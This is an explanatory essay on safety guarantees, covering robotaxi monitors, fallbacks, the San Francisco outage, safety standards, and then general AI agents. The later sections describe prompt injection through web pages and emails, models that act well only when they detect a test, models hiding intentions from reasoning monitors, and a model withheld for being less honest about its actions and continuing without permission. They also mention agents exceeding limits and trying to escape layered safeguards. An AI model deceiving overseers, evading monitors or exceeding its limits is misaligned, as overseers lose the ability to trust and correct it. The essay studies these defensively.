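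Recordings from the old conditions can't establish an upper bound, ε, on the share of episodes in the new conditions that involve new kinds of scenario. As with failure-free test miles, showing with 95% confidence that this share is below one in a million requires about three million episodes in the new conditions without a new kind of scenario. With that many episodes, engineers could measure the failure rate directly. A fleet that has just moved to a snowier city has no such episodes, so its engineers have to assume a value for ε.

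## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

The value of ε is one of many numbers assumed without verification in a proof. Brunke and colleagues list unverified assumptions among their field's open challenges, because a bounded disturbance set or a known Lipschitz constant, for example, is hard to verify before a robot starts work. Approximations add to the problem, such as when engineers treat nonlinear dynamics as linear or assume that samples are independent. Brunke and colleagues call for systematic ways to check assumptions, or at least to measure how much errors in them matter, using little operational data.

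In practice, engineers do part of the checking while the agent is running. They restrict the agent to an operating domain where the guarantee's assumptions are plausible, have it monitor for signs that it is leaving that domain, and prepare a safe response for when it does.

### Limits that the car can observe

The braking proof holds only if the road permits braking at 7 m/s², but an ordinary car can't measure the grip 30 m ahead. Its operating domain therefore has to be defined by conditions that the car or its operator can observe, such as an air temperature above 4 °C and no recent rain. These are only proxies for grip. Koopman notes that spilled liquid, oil or sand can make a road slippery even in dry weather.

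The limit also needs a margin, because a fleet can't leave the streets immediately. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city during heavy rain in November 2026. By then, one car had stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another was idling in the middle of a road. The pause followed the flooded-road recall in May and a later pause in Atlanta, where another car had driven into a flooded street. If clearing the fleet takes an hour, the operator has to stop service an hour before flooding is likely, and will lose rides whenever the forecast is wrong.

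### Checking motion against the model

The most direct monitor tests the disturbance bound. At each step, the car predicts its next speed, measures the actual speed and compares the two. If the difference is larger than the permitted disturbances and sensor errors could produce, at least one of the assumed bounds is false.

Suppose the car asks for 7 m/s² of braking and each speed reading can be off by 0.2 m/s. The change between two readings can then be off by 0.4 m/s, so the alarm threshold has to be at least 0.4 m/s to avoid false alarms. If the road gives g less deceleration than the car asked for, the true gap after t seconds is gt. The alarm is certain once gt − 0.4 exceeds 0.4, or after

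t = 0.8/g seconds

The alarm comes within 0.27 seconds on snow that permits 4 m/s², where g is 3, but it can take 1.6 seconds on a road that permits 6.5 m/s².

If the car first brakes on snow at 28.6 m, the alarm comes too late, because the car needs 50 m to stop. If it instead tests its brakes for 0.3 seconds at 60 m, the alarm comes with 54 m left and the car moving at 18.8 m/s, from which it can stop in 44 m. However, passengers would not tolerate such a test every few seconds, and a good result is little evidence that there is no ice further on.

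This monitor could have helped the four-legged robot that Borquez and colleagues tested in simulation. By checking the robot's motion, it could have detected when the total disturbance exceeded the planner's bound, though perhaps only when the robot was already touching a pole.

### Scoring inputs for novelty

Another monitor checks the input before the car acts on it. Typically, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images.

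Koopman illustrates the difficulty with training data that forms two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Most scores would flag a frozen road, which lies far from both clusters, but a damp road after rain lies between them. Suppose dry roads centre on 0 and wet roads on 10 along some scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that fits a single bell curve to all the data gets a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. It would rate a damp road at 5 as typical, even though the training data contains almost nothing near it. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example would avoid this mistake.

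Zhang and colleagues proved that no score can work for every kind of novelty without further assumptions. The UNISafe tests showed that results also depend heavily on the threshold.

The unfamiliar part of a scene may also be small. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. A person in a yellow coat fills a small part of an otherwise ordinary street image, so a novelty score for the whole image might barely change.

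### Asking whether a scene makes sense

Some scenes contain only familiar objects and still call for unusual behaviour. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the "traffic break", in which a California police car weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway with its lights on to hold back the traffic. When he first saw one, he didn't know what it was but guessed that he should stay behind the police car, whereas a Waymo car tried to drive past.

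Language models may supply some of this common sense. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues had an object detector describe the scenes a simulated car encountered, then asked a language model whether anything in the description could mislead the car. Their test scenes included a stop sign printed on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights that were switched off. The approach depends on the description, because if the detector reports "stop sign" without mentioning the billboard, the language model has no basis for flagging a problem.

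The other obstacle is the model's response time. If the model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 20 m/s covers 40 m before the answer arrives. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues split the work into two stages. A fast check compares a numerical summary of the current scene with summaries of ordinary ones, and only an unusual scene goes to a slower language model, which chooses a fallback. Meanwhile, a predictive controller keeps to plans from which every fallback is still possible. For the braking car, the slow check therefore has to start at least 68.6 m from the obstacle on a dry road, or 90 m on snow.

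The fast check detected anomalies better than larger GPT models that reasoned in words, even when it used a fairly small language model. This is evidence that the monitor can run on a moving robot. However, the controller's guarantee applies only after an alarm, so it doesn't cover scenes that the fast check classifies as ordinary.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one decision in 100,000 involves an unfamiliar scene. A monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of familiar scenes. A million decisions then contain about ten unfamiliar scenes, of which the monitor catches nine or ten. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

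πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of unfamiliar scenes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

If a self-driving car checks for unfamiliar conditions ten times a second and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it gets a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. It can't make an emergency stop each time. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate to one in a billion if errors on successive images were independent, but in practice the same odd shadow may set off all three.

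A second, slower check helps if its mistakes differ from the first check's. If it lets through 5% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, about 50 false alarms and eight or nine real ones remain, so about one in seven is real.

Engineers can measure the false alarm rate f from ordinary driving, since familiar scenes are plentiful. Measuring the detection rate d requires unfamiliar scenes, and a million decisions include only ten. Most tests therefore use scenes that somebody collected or staged, and d could be much lower for scenes that nobody thought of.

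### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Because false alarms are so common, the first response should cause little disruption. Slowing down is often enough to restore a safety margin before the cause is identified. At 10 m/s instead of 20, the car can stop within 28.6 m on any road where it can brake at 1.75 m/s² or more.

Stopping is the usual response to a more serious problem. A stationary car can't drive into anything, so a predictive safety filter can use stationary states as its terminal set. But this assumes that the place where the car stops is safe and that the car can stay there.

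Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report, describes a Waymo car that stopped on railway tracks in San Diego in November 2026 just as the gates came down. After its two passengers got out, the car reversed through a gate, which broke its rear window. Nobody was hurt.

Waiting also uses energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours during the gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. In control theory terms, being stationary was not a safe set, because the battery level was part of the state and kept falling.

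Pulling over can be worse than staying put. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. It needed to locate the pedestrian before moving, even though clearing the lane is a sensible fallback after most crashes.

The third option is to hand over to a human. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 m in that time, so it must either detect the problem early or be able to handle it alone until the driver responds. A robotaxi has no driver on board, so it has to request help from someone elsewhere.

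### Remote assistance

Koopman considers remote assistants essential to the safety of current robotaxis, because they supply the common sense that the software lacks in unusual situations. He argues that this arrangement is safe only if four conditions hold.

- **The car knows when to ask.** Machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations missing from its training data, so the car may carry on without asking.
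- **The assistant understands the situation.** A live view may not be enough. The assistant may need to see a "road closed" sign that the car passed earlier, or find out whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck.
- **The assistant has the time and the controls to solve the problem.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may prevent the assistant from moving the car remotely.
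- **The assistant's own mistakes are rare enough.** If the car asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it has no way to catch the error.

The theorems on asking for help assume that the mentor knows the safe action and answers in time, so they take the last three conditions for granted. The need for a timely answer also limits when help is useful. An assistant who needs 20 seconds to answer is too slow for a car that will travel 400 m in that time. The car has to stop or slow down first, so asking for help depends on finding a safe place to wait.

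Koopman writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure to meet one of these four conditions. This claim is hard to test because nearly any mistake counts as a failure to ask for help in time. The list is more useful for finding which part of a particular system is weak.

The conditions describe one car and one assistant, but a fleet also needs enough assistants. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo employed 70 assistants for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. If each car requested help at every false alarm in the earlier example, 3,000 cars would send 30 requests a second. The cars must therefore request help much less often, which makes them more likely to miss a case where they need it.

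### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. On the day of a larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

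In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to bring some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
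| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that needed outside help under the commission's definition, so some cars must have stopped more than once. A Waymo spokesperson also gave The Voice of San Francisco a figure of just over 800 cars. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, confuse stops with cars when they refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

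More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders moved two.

The stops still caused harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

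#### How single stops became a backlog

A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each moving car asks for help every 10 minutes on average, and the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, so a queue grows until enough cars are waiting to bring the rate down to 60. By then, 600 cars are moving and 200 are stopped, each for about 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If each car asked every 20 minutes instead, the assistants would get only 40 requests a minute and hardly any car would have to wait.

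Analysing one car at a time would miss this. If each of the 800 cars were stopped 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of more than 30 being stopped at once would be less than one in a billion. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to stop, so the stops are not independent.

Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may not see which ones to move first.

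Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers attributed the delay to the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return and to Waymo's protocol of letting passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

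#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has a fleet-wide alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark lights. In the model above, this change would bring requests back below what the assistants can handle, but it also removes the extra check at junctions where Waymo once thought it prudent.

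The change addresses only one cause of a surge. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. The November floods stopped cars for another reason. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could block roads and cut communications as well as power. Koopman and Widen had already described a mass stranding attributed to a concert elsewhere in the city overloading the mobile network. Extra assistants can't help in such a case because the cars can't reach them.

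### Unknown hazards in safety standards

ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, concerns harm caused by malfunctions. During the outage, Waymo's cars mostly behaved as designed, so looking only for malfunctions would have missed the problem.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers part of this gap. It deals with designs that are insufficient even when everything works, either because the specification leaves something out or because the technology has limits, such as a sensor's range. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. A blackout across a third of a city was a triggering condition for Waymo's confirmation checks.

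Under this standard, engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysis and testing, deal with those they find, and continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes engineers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. On the imaginary road network with 100,000 rare hazards, a million miles of finding and fixing them would barely reduce the risk.

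UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. For the braking car, the top claim might be that it doesn't hit stationary obstacles. The braking proof would support that claim only with evidence that roads in the operating domain permit braking at 7 m/s², that the distance estimate is accurate enough, and that the car detects in time when either condition stops holding. Writing out the argument shows which parts rest on mathematics and which on measurements.

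UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers tend to assess each hazard separately and consider the car safe if no single risk is unreasonable. If the limit were one event per 100 million miles for each hazard, all 100,000 hazards on the imaginary network would pass, since each occurs once in a billion miles. Together they would still cause an event every 10,000 miles.

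The people who write a safety case decide what "safe" means in it, and they may leave out losses such as a delayed ambulance. UL 4600 lists many points to consider, which makes omissions less likely. It also provides for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the claims in the case still hold. For example, if a safety case claimed that assistants answer within 30 seconds, the response times after 5 pm on the day of the outage would have shown the claim was false.

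### Binding rules

These standards are generally voluntary for companies unless a regulator requires them. In the United States, binding federal rules consist mainly of specific tests for conventional vehicle features, such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can also order a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that the agency usually looks for a pattern of losses that it can link to a specific behaviour or design fault, so it tends to use this power after losses have occurred.

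UN Regulation No. 157 requires a fallback when a driver doesn't respond: the car must come to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s within that limit takes at least 50 m. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general goal, that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's operating domain and imposed the freeway ban on Waymo. The Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service and collects data on stops of two minutes or more. San Francisco has no authority over robotaxis. KQED reports that its mayor, Daniel Lurie, has called on regulators to evolve and argues the question is now whether the cars can also perform reliably in extraordinary conditions.

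Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. It also opposed a requirement to publicly disclose later changes to its operating domain, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already publishes a description. Outsiders depend on such disclosures to judge how well fallbacks work. At a conference with the commission on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then published it three weeks later.

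A state law, AB 1777, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. It also provides for emergency zones that the cars must avoid. The dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold would far exceed the 30-second limit, but the limit covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars waiting at a dark junction.

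## Guarantees for general-purpose AI agents

Engineers can define a driverless car's operating domain with a map and a list of permitted weather conditions. A general-purpose AI agent, typically a language model that can browse the web, run programs and send messages, has no such boundary, because its users keep finding new tasks for it. A guarantee for the agent needs the same parts as one for a car, but most of them are harder to specify.

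The braking car's state was two numbers, but a general-purpose agent's state includes the text it has read so far, the files and accounts it can reach, and whatever its actions affect outside the computer. If the agent emails a supplier, the state also includes the supplier's beliefs, which no sensor measures.

The disturbance is everything that reaches the agent from outside, such as web pages, emails and the output of other programs. The braking proof relied on a lower limit on grip, but text has no comparable limit. A web page can contain any sentence, including one that an attacker wrote to give the agent new instructions (prompt injection). The disturbance set is bounded, since a page of 3,000 characters can take only finitely many forms, but the bound is too loose to be useful, just as allowing any grip from 0 to 8 m/s² left no moving car certified as safe.

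An engineer can easily define the failure set when failure means "more than £500 left the account today", but nobody has a formula for "the advice misled the user".

### A payment rule that admits a proof

A proof is possible if the engineer picks a harm that a formula can describe and makes the agent act through a gate. Suppose an agent pays a small firm's bills. It has no access to the bank itself and can only send requests to a short program, the gate, which keeps a list P of approved payees, a daily budget B and the total S paid so far that day. The gate approves a payment of amount a to payee p only if

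p is in P, a > 0, and S + a ≤ B

It then adds a to S. S stays at or below B after any number of requests, because it starts the day at zero, an approved payment leaves it at B or below, and a refused one leaves it unchanged.

This is a safety filter whose safe set is S ≤ B. Unlike the car, the gate always has a safe action, because it can refuse. The proof also doesn't depend on what the agent has read or how it reasons, so it holds for any web page and any language model.

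The guarantee depends on assumptions about the software around the agent. If the gate handles two requests for £300 at the same moment, and both checks read S = 0 before either payment updates it, the agent spends £600 on a £500 budget. The gate therefore has to finish one request before it starts the next. The agent must also have no other way to spend the money, such as a card number saved in a web browser.

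The rule covers only one kind of harm. An agent with a budget of £500 a day could follow it and still waste £182,500 a year on goods the firm doesn't need. It could also pay a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name, put confidential data in a payment reference, or persuade an employee to make a blocked transfer by hand. A rule that lets an agent write only to one folder has similar gaps, because the agent can leave a harmful script there that another program with wider permissions may run.

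Better rules account for where data came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one language model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted text. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the emails and web pages. The software that runs the program tracks the origin of each value and checks it against a policy before every tool call. An email therefore can't add a step to the program, and the policy can stop it from supplying a payee's address. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, the system solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An attacker can still put a lie in an email and have the agent repeat it in a summary.

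### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to much more capable systems. According to bgold (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI" in September 2023, and a larger group described a broader family of methods the following May. That group's paper is Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

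- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

In the braking example, these correspond to the dynamics with their disturbance set, the failure set, and the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

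| Component | Scale | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | A trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | Human judges follow their intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that humans might want, in every context (7) |
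| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Improvised tests (1) | Automated attempts to provoke failures (4) | A proof that people can read and check (10) |

The payment gate does very well on two of the scales, since its proof is short enough to read and needs almost no model of the world outside the gate. But its specification is only at level 3, because it covers the system's outputs (money leaving the account) rather than their consequences (the firm being defrauded). To prove anything about consequences, the engineer needs a world model.

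Dalrymple and colleagues consider the verifier strong enough only at level 8 and above, where it can at least calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered. They regard ordinary testing as inadequate for dangerous systems. They note that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Its test results and later behaviour would then come from different distributions, so the statistical guarantees used for robots would no longer apply.

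Proofs about software already take a lot of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI can do most of it, perhaps through an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and so can't directly affect the world. People wouldn't have to trust this agent, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one and can be done with a few hundred lines of code.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million over three to five years to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by David Dalrymple. So far, guarantees for narrow systems are much closer to practical use than guarantees for general-purpose agents. Among the narrow cases, Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

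### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The obvious objection is that people, markets and ecosystems are too complex for an accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

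(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is only 37% over 1,000 steps. Reaching 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and somebody must justify that figure for a model that includes human behaviour.

One suggestion is to keep the model of people deliberately vague, so that it only lists things a person might do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of them happens. This list works like the disturbance set and has the same drawback, because the more it includes, the harder it is to prove the system safe. For example, if it includes a reader who does something disastrous after any email, the verifier can't certify an agent that sends email.

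Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That does not seem to follow, because a dangerous agent has to predict the world only well enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier has to rule out every way harm could occur. Their stronger point is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

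Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, an engineer needs a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a system that optimises hard against the measure tends to find advice that scores well and is still harmful, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues propose cautious specifications that rule out more than necessary, and specifications for a whole system instead of its parts. For example, an engineer can define a collision without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

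Even with a good specification, the proof covers only the model. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 formal requirements. Some requirements seemed to hold in simulation but exceeded what the physical hardware could do, although monitors did detect the faults that the engineers introduced on purpose.

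These objections apply much more strongly to a guarantee that an agent will do no harm than to a guarantee about an interface. A DNA synthesiser can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without predicting what anyone will do with the product, but its guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

### Whether fixing problems one at a time is enough

If guarantees remain narrow, it matters how far developers can get without them. An older exchange on an online AI safety forum sets out the disagreement well.

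One participant argued that developers can't deal with a long tail of risks by fixing problems as they turn up, and illustrated this with fire insurance. Suppose the size x of a claim has a probability density proportional to 1/x^k, with k between 1 and 2. The expected claim is then infinite, and it stays infinite no matter how many of the common, smaller fires the company learns to prevent.

Critics replied that real losses have a ceiling, since an insurer can't pay out more than the value of everything it covers. A ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but much of the argument still holds. With k = 2 and a ceiling of 10,000 times the smallest claim, preventing every fire below 100 times the smallest claim eliminates 99% of fires but only 45% of the expected loss. The original poster agreed that losses are usually bounded, and said the problem generally comes from many unrelated rare events,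 as on the imaginary road network with 100,000 hazards.

The main opponent pointed to large technology companies, which release software full of bugs, fix them as they appear and still create enormous value. On this view, a product only needs a failure rate below some threshold, which testing can often achieve. The reply was that such software would be unacceptable if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody. A single fault in trading software can also ruin a company, as happened to Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty deployment there sent unintended orders to the market for about 45 minutes. A gate that capped the firm's total orders, like the payment gate, could have limited the loss without anyone having to foresee the fault.

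They also disagreed about catastrophe. The opponent expected AI systems to make stupid and sometimes fatal mistakes, but doubted that a mistake could destroy humanity, because that would take a system that was trying to do so. On this view, a system competent enough to succeed in an unprecedented situation would also handle rare cases well. Both recognised a weakness in this argument, which is that an AI's capabilities could generalise well while its goals generalise badly, so that it handles a rare case skilfully but for the wrong purpose.

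By the end of the discussion, the two participants' views were closer than they had seemed. The advocate of guarantees described them as one of several ways to handle a long tail, and neither participant thought current knowledge justified confidence that AI systems will be safe by default.

### Safety filters for language models

Researchers have begun to apply reachability analysis and safety filters directly to language models. For text alone, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added, so the dynamics are known exactly. But with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token continuations, far too many to check individually. A learned classifier also has to decide which texts count as failures.

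Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, therefore work with the language model's internal activations, much as latent safety filters for robots work with encoded images. They learn a value function that estimates whether the text is heading towards harmful content. A monitor uses it to raise an alarm several tokens before the harmful words appear, and a filter uses it to steer the text away from harm while changing the activations as little as possible. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, they report earlier and more accurate detection than competing methods and fewer unsafe outputs.

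The harm an agent does usually comes from the consequences of its outputs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya et al., 2025) argues that most guardrails for language models only detect and block bad outputs, which can itself be dangerous if the agent is halfway through a task. For example, a model that is steering a car can't make the situation safe by declining to answer. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a filter that predicts where an action will lead and replaces risky actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, the filter helped language model agents avoid collisions and bankruptcy while still performing their tasks.

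Because these value functions are learned, the best evidence for them is a low error rate in tests. But thousands of ordinary conversations without an error reveal little about how they will perform against an attacker, who chooses prompts to cause errors and can keep trying until one works.

### What developers do now

AI developers mostly rely on tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that leading companies' policies call for evaluations designed to bring out everything a model can do, during training and both before and after deployment. These policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient.

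Some developers now want to organise this evidence into safety cases, as UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about safety cases "nascent".

In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

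The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. Developers should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The automated graders that score a model shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

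卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Someone who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure whether this would be enough but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented.

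The same post discusses OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking for permission. This is good evidence that the tests can find such faults and that the company will act on them, but much weaker evidence that the tests find most of them.

After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their limits, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for detecting, containing and reporting such incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

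By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and surrounds them with several layers of protection. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, which corresponds roughly to level 4 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

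Extra layers of safeguards, like a car's repeated checks for unfamiliar scenes, help only if they don't all fail on the same cases. A capable agent trying to escape its safeguards may well look for actions that get past every layer, so the overall failure rate can't be found by multiplying the rates measured for each layer separately.

Engineers could still prove that parts of such a system behave correctly. The rule that pauses a training run when an alert goes unanswered is about as simple as the payment gate, and they could verify it in the same way. But the rule acts only on alerts, and engineers would have to rely on testing to check whether the monitor raises one when it should.
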